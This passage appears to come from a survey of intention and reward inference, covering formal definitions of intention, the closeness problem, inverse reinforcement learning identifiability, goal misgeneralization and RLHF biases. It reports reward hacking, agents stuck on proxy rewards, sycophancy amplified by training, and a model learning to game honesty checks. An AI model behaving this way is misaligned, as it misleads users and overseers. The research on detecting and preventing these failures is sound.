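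The newer definition instead applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. If the program's choice of video determines whether the user watches, the program intends the user to watch, but it doesn't if the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent cares about.

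Kamm's party example shows that testing for intention by removing an effect can give a different answer from testing by guaranteeing it. If the guests wouldn't feel indebted, the hostess would face the cleaning alone and cancel the party, so by the 2015 definition she intends them to feel indebted. If they were certain to feel indebted even without a party, she would still hold it, because the party would be worth 10 and staying in would be worth 0. By the 2024 definition, she therefore intends only the fun, which is also Kamm's view.

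Kamm takes a similar view of the loop track, where she thinks an agent may turn the trolley because it will hit the man, without intending that it hit him. Under the 2024 definition, whether the agent intends the collision depends on how we draw the diagram. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, the trolley stops whenever it hits the man, so a guaranteed collision would save the five without anyone touching the switch, and the agent intends the collision. If we suppose instead that an undiverted trolley would still reach the five from the front, a guaranteed collision on the side track would not save them, and the agent does not intend it.

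### The same walk, opposite intentions

Both definitions start from what the agent wants, which the neighbour doesn't know. In the version of the garden where the short path is the only way to the station, the neighbour can learn from the record only that the walker's two weights add up to 3. The effort of taking the path subtracts 1, so the walk is worth 2 to her, and staying at home is worth 0. The table applies both definitions to five pairs of weights that fit this record equally well.

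| w_goal | w_effect | Walk without arriving | Walk without trampling | Home, arrival guaranteed | Home, trampling guaranteed | She intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | to arrive |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | to arrive |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | to arrive |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | both |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | to trample |

By the 2015 definition, she intends an effect if removing it makes the walk worth less than staying at home. By the 2024 definition, she intends it if staying at home with the effect guaranteed would be worth at least 2. In the fourth row, neither effect counts as intended on its own, because the other is reason enough to walk. If we remove both, the walk is worth −1, and if we guarantee both, staying at home is worth 3, so she intends both.

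The two definitions agree in every row, but the results for the second and last rows are opposite, even though the woman behaves identically in both. A better definition of intention would not help the neighbour, because he could already use either of these to infer her intentions from his beliefs about her weights. Any uncertainty about how the weights are split would leave him uncertain about her intentions too.

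The first three rows show that the reverse inference is limited too. She intends only to arrive, whether she dislikes trampling, doesn't care about it or mildly enjoys it, so even if the neighbour could read her intentions directly, he would not know her reward function.

### Inferring intention from responses

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that doesn't require the observer to know what the agent wants. They represent an agent by its policy in the original situation and in every altered version of it. The observer fixes one or more outcomes at the values that the agent's usual policy would have produced. If the agent then changes its policy, and fixing fewer of those outcomes would not have had this effect, it behaviourally intended them.

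They prove that this definition agrees with the earlier one under two assumptions. The agent must choose an optimal policy in every altered situation, and it must choose the alternative policy unless another is strictly better. The proof relies on the fact that fixing an outcome at the value the usual policy would give it doesn't change what that policy is worth. So if an optimal agent switches, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is the condition for intending the outcome. Conversely, an optimal agent switches if the alternative has become better, and the second assumption makes it switch if the two are equally good.

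A free taxi that takes the walker to the station without touching the flowers would come close to guaranteeing her arrival. Under the second row of the table, she would take the taxi, because it is worth 3 to her and walking is worth 2. Under the last row, the taxi is worth nothing to her and she would still cross the flower bed. If she took the taxi, that would show that her weight on trampling is at most 1, the value of the effort the taxi saves her, but not whether she likes or dislikes trampling. The definition requires her response to a changed situation, and the neighbour has only ever seen her without a taxi.

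Ward and colleagues applied the definition to the CoinRun agents. For agents that ran on to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of them, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get the coin. Both kinds of agent, however, had earned a reward for getting it in training. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues admit they did not do because there are too many.

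They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey", so it intended that word as a means.

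A final example gave a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone. Alternatively, they suggest that naming it may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence was meant only to hold one outcome fixed, that the user knows how to make C-4, but it also gave the model new information, so the change in its behaviour has more than one explanation.

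The behavioural definition also applies very widely. A thermostat turns the heating off when something else warms the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that almost anything that adapts may qualify, and say that the definition is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent.

### Effects too close to separate

Some effects are so closely tied to an agent's means that, even if we know everything she wants, it is unclear whether she could intend the means without intending the effects. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's example of explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. They blow him up with dynamite and then say that they meant only to blow him into pieces, and that his death was a side effect.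 Foot thought this defence ridiculous but admitted it would be hard to say where to draw the line.

The defence is easy to adapt. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone agrees to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He says he intended to kill a mammal and that it was irrelevant to him that the mammal was human. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) explains the objection that intentions can be so fine-grained that hardly anyone who does harm needs to intend it. The doctrine of double effect would then permit much that it was supposed to forbid.

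Jonathan Bennett raised the problem for Terror Bomber, who needs the civilians only to *look* dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, answers that the bomber makes them look dead by killing them, not by using holograms, so the killing is one of his means. Delaney finds a case by Mark Johnston harder. An enemy in a fortress will surrender if its video screens show nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The images of the explosions cause the surrender, and the deaths don't contribute to it.

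Delaney rejects stipulating that anyone who makes something appear true, knowing that this will also make it true, intends it to be true. He thinks this would bend the concept of intention to get the desired moral verdict. He prefers to say that some effects are too close together for a rational agent to intend one without the other, so a rational agent who intends to detonate a bomb over civilians also intends to kill them. He relies on Foot's notion of felt closeness to decide when this applies, and concedes that no one has made that notion precise.

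According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn instead based the distinction on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves her purpose and harms them, even if she does not intend the harm itself. His criterion covers Foot's explorers, who need the fat man's body out of the way. But it also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, an act that defenders of double effect usually want to permit because his death is a side effect.

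Others accept the fine distinctions. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes followers of Aquinas who think that a person can fire a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range, knowing it will kill him, and intend only to incapacitate him. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the versions of the objection and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

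The formal definitions have the same problem in their choice of variables. In the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the collision and the death are separate variables, the agent intends only the collision. If a single variable stands for both, she intends the death. They suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Whether she intends the death then depends on how she sees the situation, which an onlooker would have to find out.

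In Johnston's case, an observer could at least imagine testing whether the attackers would be just as willing to bomb an evacuated city that still looked inhabited on the enemy's screens. If they would, the deaths were not part of their plan. The explorers can't be tested this way, because blowing a man to pieces always kills him.

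## What goes wrong when the learned reward is used elsewhere

The neighbour can't tell how the walker feels about the flowers, but for some purposes he doesn't need to. Suppose he wants a delivery robot to get to the station the way she does, and the short path is still the only one. Every pair of weights that fits her record makes the walk worth 2 and staying at home worth 0, so the robot will take the short path whichever pair he gives it. The choice of pair matters if he wants to predict whether she would use a longer path that spares the flowers. She would take it if the weights were 6 for arriving and −3 for trampling, but not if they were 3 and 0.

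### When any candidate will do

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They first group together all reward functions that would produce the same data from a given source, such as a full record of an agent's choices. With unlimited data, a sensible learner finds the group that contains the true reward, but has no reason to prefer one member to another. They then group the rewards again by whether they give the same result in a particular use, such as the same optimal policies. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if all rewards that produce the same data also give the same result.

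In a fixed environment, almost every data source examined leaves some ambiguity about the reward, but not enough to prevent computing an optimal policy. The exception is a set of error-free comparisons, in which someone judges which of two courses of events is better but never by how much. She might rank arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above missing the train. We can't tell from her ranking whether she would risk a shortcut that is equally likely to get her there on time or make her miss the train.

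### A slightly different environment

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in a simulator whose physics is slightly off. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities of the old and new environments, and let L(s, a) be any list of numbers, one for each action in each state. Then there is a reward function with two properties:

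- Under τ₁, it has the same average as the true reward for every state and action, so the agent's behaviour in the old environment can't rule it out.
- Under τ₂, its average is L(s, a) wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

So where the environment has changed, the learned reward can be almost anything.

On the muddy day, crossing the flower bed took the walker to the station with probability 0.9 and left her stuck with probability 0.1. Her choices can reveal at most the average reward for crossing, which was 9. Suppose the council now spreads gravel, and her chance of getting across rises to 0.95. The candidates below all fit the old behaviour:

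| Reward for arriving | Reward for getting stuck | Average before the gravel | Average after the gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 4.5 |
| −209 | 1,971 | 9 | −100 |

The new average equals any chosen number L if the reward for arriving is 2L − 9 and the reward for getting stuck is 171 − 18L. The proof of the theorem is the same calculation in general form, with two equations, one for each environment, and an unknown reward for each possible next state. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

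A smaller change in the environment doesn't remove the problem. If the gravel raised her chance of arriving only from 0.9 to 0.901, the average could still be −100, with rewards of −10,891 for arriving and 98,109 for getting stuck. The neighbour may reasonably dismiss such numbers and assume that every reward lies between −100 and 100. The new average must then lie between about 3.9 and 15.1 if her chance rises to 0.95, and between about 8.9 and 9.1 if it rises to 0.901. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't guarantee a safe transfer, but it doesn't show that a sensible method will choose a bizarre reward.

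*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) strengthens the result. It uses a measure of distance between rewards with a maximum of 1, which is the distance between a reward and its negative. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, then for every policy that an observer might have seen, the largest distance between two candidate rewards in the new environment is 1. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

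### Rewards that ignore where the agent lands

Theorem 4.2 depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If crossing the bed has the same reward whether or not the walker gets stuck, that reward must be 9, and the gravel doesn't change it. Researchers often restrict rewards this way for convenience, but Skalse and colleagues point out that doing so assumes the true reward has the restricted form.

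The restriction also leaves the ambiguity of potential shaping, which gives the observer one free number for each state. In the earlier example with two states, the agent left A for B 80% of the time, and four different rewards explained this equally well. Now suppose someone locks the door between the two, so that trying to go leaves her in A, just as staying does. Only the immediate rewards can then affect her choice, and the four candidates give very different predictions:

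| Reward for going | Reward for staying in A | Reward per step in B | Odds of trying the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.78 | −1.61 | −1 | 32,000 to 1 on |
| −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 4 to 1 on |
| −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.15 | even |
| −9.22 | −1.61 | 1 | 2,000 to 1 against |

An agent who enjoys going keeps pushing at the door, while one who put up with going only for the sake of B stops.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to carry over a reward of this restricted kind. They first fix a normalisation, such as the economists' reference action, which selects one reward from all those that fit. They then solve the equations for the old and new environments together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated reward than solving them one after the other. Their guarantees concern the selected reward, which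 may not be the agent's own. In the example, setting the reward for staying to zero in both A and B gives going a reward of 15.9. Under this reward, she would try the locked door nearly eight million times for each time she stays put, although the normalisation made no difference to her predicted behaviour while the door was open.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a sufficient condition under which a reward learned from a single expert still works after local changes in the transition probabilities. Its guarantee for transfer to arbitrary transition probabilities requires at least two experts whose environments differ enough.

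### Treating means as ends

An observer may also make the more systematic mistake of taking a state's value for its reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that confuses value with reward would still reward the steps Alice takes towards her goals, but Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which a slight confusion leads to the worst possible result.

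Their example has three states, and the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step over the long run:

- In the *common state* the reward is 0. The action "move" takes the agent on to the intermediate state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- In the *intermediate state* the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- At the *goal* the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

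Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. An agent that always moves spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. On average, it earns 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Suppose the designers give the agent a slightly wrong reward, a *proxy*, which is M/20 = 5 in the intermediate state and correct everywhere else. The agent can earn 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state, whereas going round the loop earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. The proxy reward is still twenty times larger at the goal, but the agent can collect it only once every 100 steps. Any proxy reward above about 1.01 in the intermediate state would keep the agent there.

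The intermediate state is bad in itself, but its value is high because the long wait is over and the goal is one step away. With the common state's value set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that mix the true reward with the value. They prove that any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, leads to an average of −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers used here, a share of 2.1% is enough.

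Potential shaping also makes the reward reflect future prospects, but without discounting it adds nothing while the agent stays in the same state. The proxy, by contrast, rewards the agent again for every step it spends in the intermediate state.

A standard way of learning rewards can produce such a proxy. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. But people may also consider the state in which a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model a person as judging a clip by the reward collected along the way plus the value of the final state.

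Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The program treats this difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, the learned reward would be 0, 97 and 99, and an agent trained on it would stay in the intermediate state. With longer clips, the program recovers a mixture of reward and value.

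Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties. Completing the level ends the game, and the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent on a learned reward that was high near the top of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

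Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, which learns its reward from transcripts of professional sessions. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, as a step towards resisting it for longer. An AI that gets a reward for each such minute could keep asking for single minutes, since a cured patient would stop coming. The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state example, not to this hypothetical case. Marklund and colleagues expect that learned rewards in practice will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value.

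### Learners that acquire the wrong goal

In all these cases, someone is wrong about a goal that another agent already has. A machine can also acquire the wrong goal from its training, even if its trainers gave it the right reward. An observer who has misread the walker can correct the mistake by learning more about her, but trainers whose machine has the wrong goal must change the machine. Both problems arise when two goals fit the same experience. Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the CoinRun experiment.

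When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the wall where it had been in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a similar experiment with a piece of cheese in a maze, the agents needed much more variation. They kept using the cheese's position as a guide until the area where it could appear in training was quite large.

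An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also worked out, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while the baseline was 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned the right goal.

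It was also hard to determine which wrong goal the agents had learned, because "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted their behaviour equally well. To distinguish between the two, the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. Yet the critic, the part of the program that estimates value, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The reward for the coin, the critic's estimates and the agent's actions each corresponded to a different goal, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

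In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Like the agent on the ladder, they treated a means as an end. But here the reward was correct, and the agents went wrong in learning from it.

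*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general result of this kind. If a training environment can't distinguish between two goals, training in it may produce a learner with the unintended one. The paper applies this to honesty. A machine whose answers people check may learn to predict the result of the check rather than to be honest, even if every check during training was correct.

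Language models can learn a position, much as the CoinRun agents did. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every training question, but the models learned to favour the position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data not in the training set.

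Adding situations that separate the two goals can help, as it did with the randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find such situations without knowing the wrong goal in advance. The method still assumes that the trainers can create these situations and have a reliable reward for them.

### Rewards learned from preferences

When a program infers the reward from people's judgements, it may get the reward wrong, and a machine trained on that reward may then acquire yet another goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls errors in the inferred reward "reward confusion" when they come from misleading correlations in the data.

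Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, isolated this error in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they generated preferences from a known true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and tested it on new comparisons of the same kind. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

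| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward increased with this backward movement, so it was highest when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

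The spinning robot successfully pursued the wrong reward. It scored 45 on the learned reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored 3.4 on it, so poor training can't explain these failures. Testing the learned reward on more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the robots ended up in situations that those comparisons hardly covered. When the researchers removed irrelevant information about joint angles and speeds from the reaching task, the robot did far better, although the reward's accuracy on comparisons improved only slightly.

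### Length and agreement in language models

Companies use similar comparisons to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, a *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. In the comparisons, better answers also tend to be longer, more confident and more agreeable to the user. A reward model may give weight to any of these features.

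*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. If a feature accompanied quality perfectly, the data would determine only the sum of their two weights, as with the walker's goal and its effect. Moya and colleagues assume that the features are not perfectly linked, so the data determine each weight. They prove that the weight on the accompanying feature is still generally not zero, even with unlimited data.

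Suppose that the preferred answer is the better one in 75% of comparisons, and that the better answer is also the longer one in 90%. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 70% of comparisons, their equations give length a weight of zero, because length adds nothing to what quality already predicts. If the preferred answer is instead the longer one in 75%, length and quality get equal weights. The extra five points might come from a third property that people like and that longer answers tend to have. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the unwanted weight more precise but would not remove it.

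Researchers tested a language model on choices between imaginary hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in training the better hotels also tended to differ in features such as lobby size and number of employees. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases like those in training, in 74% when the researchers removed the link between these irrelevant features and the better hotel, and in 64% when they reversed it.

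They then added *ties*, which are pairs of equally good hotels with very different irrelevant features, and chose the winner of each at random. This teaches the model that the irrelevant features don't predict the choice. Accuracy stayed at 92% on familiar cases and rose to 83% and 87% on the other two. In the example with answers of different lengths, if half of the training pairs were ties, quality would have six times the weight of length instead of the same weight. But someone has to recognise which options are equally good. In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a discussion of the work, the researchers agree that if people can judge only how good an answer looks after careful inspection, training on ties can't make the model exceed that standard.

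In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the features inside the reward model. Their reward model divides its internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. They train the other part to contain nothing that predicts people's choices. The resulting rewards were less sensitive to length and flattery than those of a standard model. However, if length predicted people's choices in the training data as well as quality did, nothing in this procedure would keep length out of the part that determines the reward.

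Training a chatbot on a flawed reward can make it agree with users more often, even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this problem to the preference data. If the people who compare answers are biased in a particular way, the learned reward favours agreement over correctness. Training then increases agreement when agreeable answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among the chatbot's original answers. For example, if 10% of the original answers go along with a user's false claim but 30% of the highest-scoring ones do, training the chatbot towards high scores will raise the share above 10%.

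Developers can try to correct for an unwanted feature they know about, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models remain biased. Some give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models, and this bias is so entangled with the content of the answers that a simple correction can't remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature can push the chatbot towards other features that raise its score. If developers penalise length, the chatbot may become more flattering or more confident instead. The paper also describes earlier work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

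## Separating the effects by changing the situation

While the only way to the station runs through the flower bed, the neighbour can learn no more than the sum of the walker's two weights. If a second path avoids the flowers, she can reach the station without trampling them, and he can learn from which path she chooses. He can learn still more by varying the length of the clean path. Suppose it takes k units of effort, while the short path takes 1. An optimal walker crosses the bed if w_goal + w_effect − 1 is at least w_goal − k, which means that k is at least 1 − w_effect. If her weight on trampling is −1, she takes the clean path when k is less than 2 and crosses the bed when k is more than 2. So the neighbour only has to find the k at which she switches, and then w_effect = 1 − k.

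He can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If he is sure it lies between 0 and 8, he sets the cost to 4 on the first morning, and her choice rules out half the range. After ten mornings, he knows the switching point to within 0.01. If she likes trampling by more than 1, though, she will refuse even an effortless clean path, and he would have to pay her to use it.

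### A maze with two attractions

Amin and Singh built a general method on this idea. Their observer chooses a series of environments and sees the agent's optimal policy in each, while the reward stays the same. In one of their examples, an agent in a small maze takes a shortest route to square x from wherever it starts, and stays there. The agent may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and go through y whenever a shortest route to x allows this. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze.

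The observer then moves the walls. In a second maze, the agent's behaviour shows that y does attract it. In a third, it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If the agent's discount factor is 0.8 and it stays wherever it ends up, its choice of y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that 0.8⁴ × R(y) is at least 0.8¹¹ × R(x). The reward for y is therefore at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward for x.

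The doubt about y was experimental ambiguity, and moving the walls reduced it. Representational ambiguity remains in every maze, so Amin and Singh count an observer as successful if he finds the reward without determining its scale or an added constant. If the agent is indifferent between all states, they accept any answer.

### Measuring every state with gambles

Suppose first that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh's procedure begins by finding the agent's best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.

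Next, the experimenter gives her a choice in each of the other states. She can stay there permanently or take a gamble that sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, the gamble's expected reward is 1 − α per step. Her current state's reward is therefore at most 1 − α if she takes the gamble and at least 1 − α if she refuses. He then adjusts α to halve the range of possible rewards again, for all the states at once.

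With d states and a permitted error of ε, the procedure needs on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it uses seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

The procedure would narrow the range of possible values for R(B) in the corridor. With R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1, an optimal agent's walk from A through B to C showed only that R(B) was between −9 and 1. Suppose the true R(B) is −5. The paired choices show that B is the worst state and C the best, so on the new scale B is 0, C is 1 and A is 5/6, or about 0.833. At A, the agent refuses gambles worth 0.5 and 0.75, takes one worth 0.875, refuses one worth 0.8125 and takes one worth 0.844. Converted back to the old scale, these five choices place R(B) between −5.4 and −4.3.

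### When the experimenter can only build walls

Amin and Singh's more realistic experimenter has a limited set of environments and wants to learn as much as possible from a few of them. They propose a *greedy* rule. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. An experiment never rules out more candidates later than it would have at the start. Using this fact, they prove that the greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

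They tested the rule on a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could put up walls and see the agent's full policy, and its error was its largest mistake about any square's reward. To see how well a learner could do with a single maze, they tried 100 random mazes, applying Ng and Russell's selection rule to each with ten different penalties. Even the best combination of maze and penalty had an error above 5.

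After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error had fallen to 0.27. The better of two learners that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy learner had reached after only 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is large enough that a learner could have missed one of the smaller rewards, which were only 1, almost entirely. The random learners also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because they had learned all they could from mazes of that kind.

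Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh continued this work with Nan Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to Cao and colleagues, both papers show that if a reward depends only on the state, suitably chosen environments determine it up to scale and an added constant.

### Two environments can be enough

If the agent is soft-optimal, an observer may need far fewer environments. One environment leaves him free to choose the value v(s) of every state. A second environment, with transition probabilities P̃, discount factor γ̃ and observed policy π̃, gives him another free set of values ṽ(s). But the reward has to be the same in both:

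λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)
= λ log π̃(a | s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s)

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Usually that leaves only the harmless freedom to add a constant. The exceptions are pairs of environments that are too alike. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues therefore requires the pair to be *value-distinguishing*, which means that the equations

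w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. Put differently, no shaping term may fit both environments unless it merely adds a constant to the reward. If two sets of values both solved the first equations, their differences would solve the second. So when the pair is value-distinguishing, only one reward explains both policies, apart from a constant.

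The agent who left A for B 80% of the time is a simple example, with the locked door as the second environment. With γ = 0.9 in both environments, the condition for staying in A is 0.1w(A) = 0.1w̃(A), and the condition for trying the door is w(A) − 0.9w(B) = 0.1w̃(A). Together they imply that w(B) = w(A), so the pair of environments is value-distinguishing. If she tries the locked door half the time, only one of the four rewards that fitted her earlier behaviour still fits, the one with v(B) = 1.54.

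A change in patience can also separate the effects. Suppose the door stays open but the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent who likes going for its own sake and doesn't care about B still goes 80% of the time. One who hates the trip and makes it only for B (the case with v(B) = 10) now goes about once in 150 times.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave a program the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and ran the program from six random starting points. It reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the reward from all six starting points, up to a constant and a small numerical error.

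The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly, and Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can matter a lot when the equations are nearly degenerate. Suppose the door in the second environment sticks 1% of the time instead of being locked. The pair of environments is still value-distinguishing, but the agent who likes going for its own sake goes 80% of the time, and the one who goes only for the sake of B goes 79.8% of the time. An observer would need about 200,000 observations to tell them apart.

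### Checking the condition, and doing without it

Rolland and colleagues replaced this condition on all possible functions w and w̃ with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P_a¹ and I − γ₂P_a² side by side, where the superscripts stand for the two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, and the required rank is one less than the total of 2n columns because of the harmless constant. For three experts, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

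If the experts differ only in patience, whether the reward can be identified depends on how much their actions influence the state. The differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked in the same way, must have rank n − 1. This condition fails when the state includes an exogenous variable such as the weather, which the actions don't affect.

In 100 random problems with 18 states, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held on a 100-square grid where the experts sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring square. It held both when the experts differed in how often they slipped and when they differed only in their discount factors. Real observers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and a tiny error can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin that grows with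 the possible error.

An observer can sometimes train an optimal agent without knowing the true reward. Suppose he has watched two experts and wants to train an agent for a third environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the two experts will produce an optimal agent there if and only if watching a third expert in that environment would not narrow the candidate rewards further. They tested this on a grid with wind, another exogenous variable. After four experts in different winds, adding more made no difference, and a visibly wrong reward still produced the right policy for a new pattern of wind. In a model of business investment, observing two firms facing mild swings in productivity was enough to predict a firm's behaviour under swings 15 times larger than the larger of the two.

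### Deadlines

An agent with a deadline faces a new problem at every step, so an observer can sometimes learn from one environment what would otherwise take several. Suppose the agent is in A with two decisions left. If she is still in A at the last one, going to B can't lead to anything further, so the frequencies of her choices show how she values going and staying in themselves. At the decision before that, going would also give her one step in B. Comparing the two lets an observer work out the reward for being in B.

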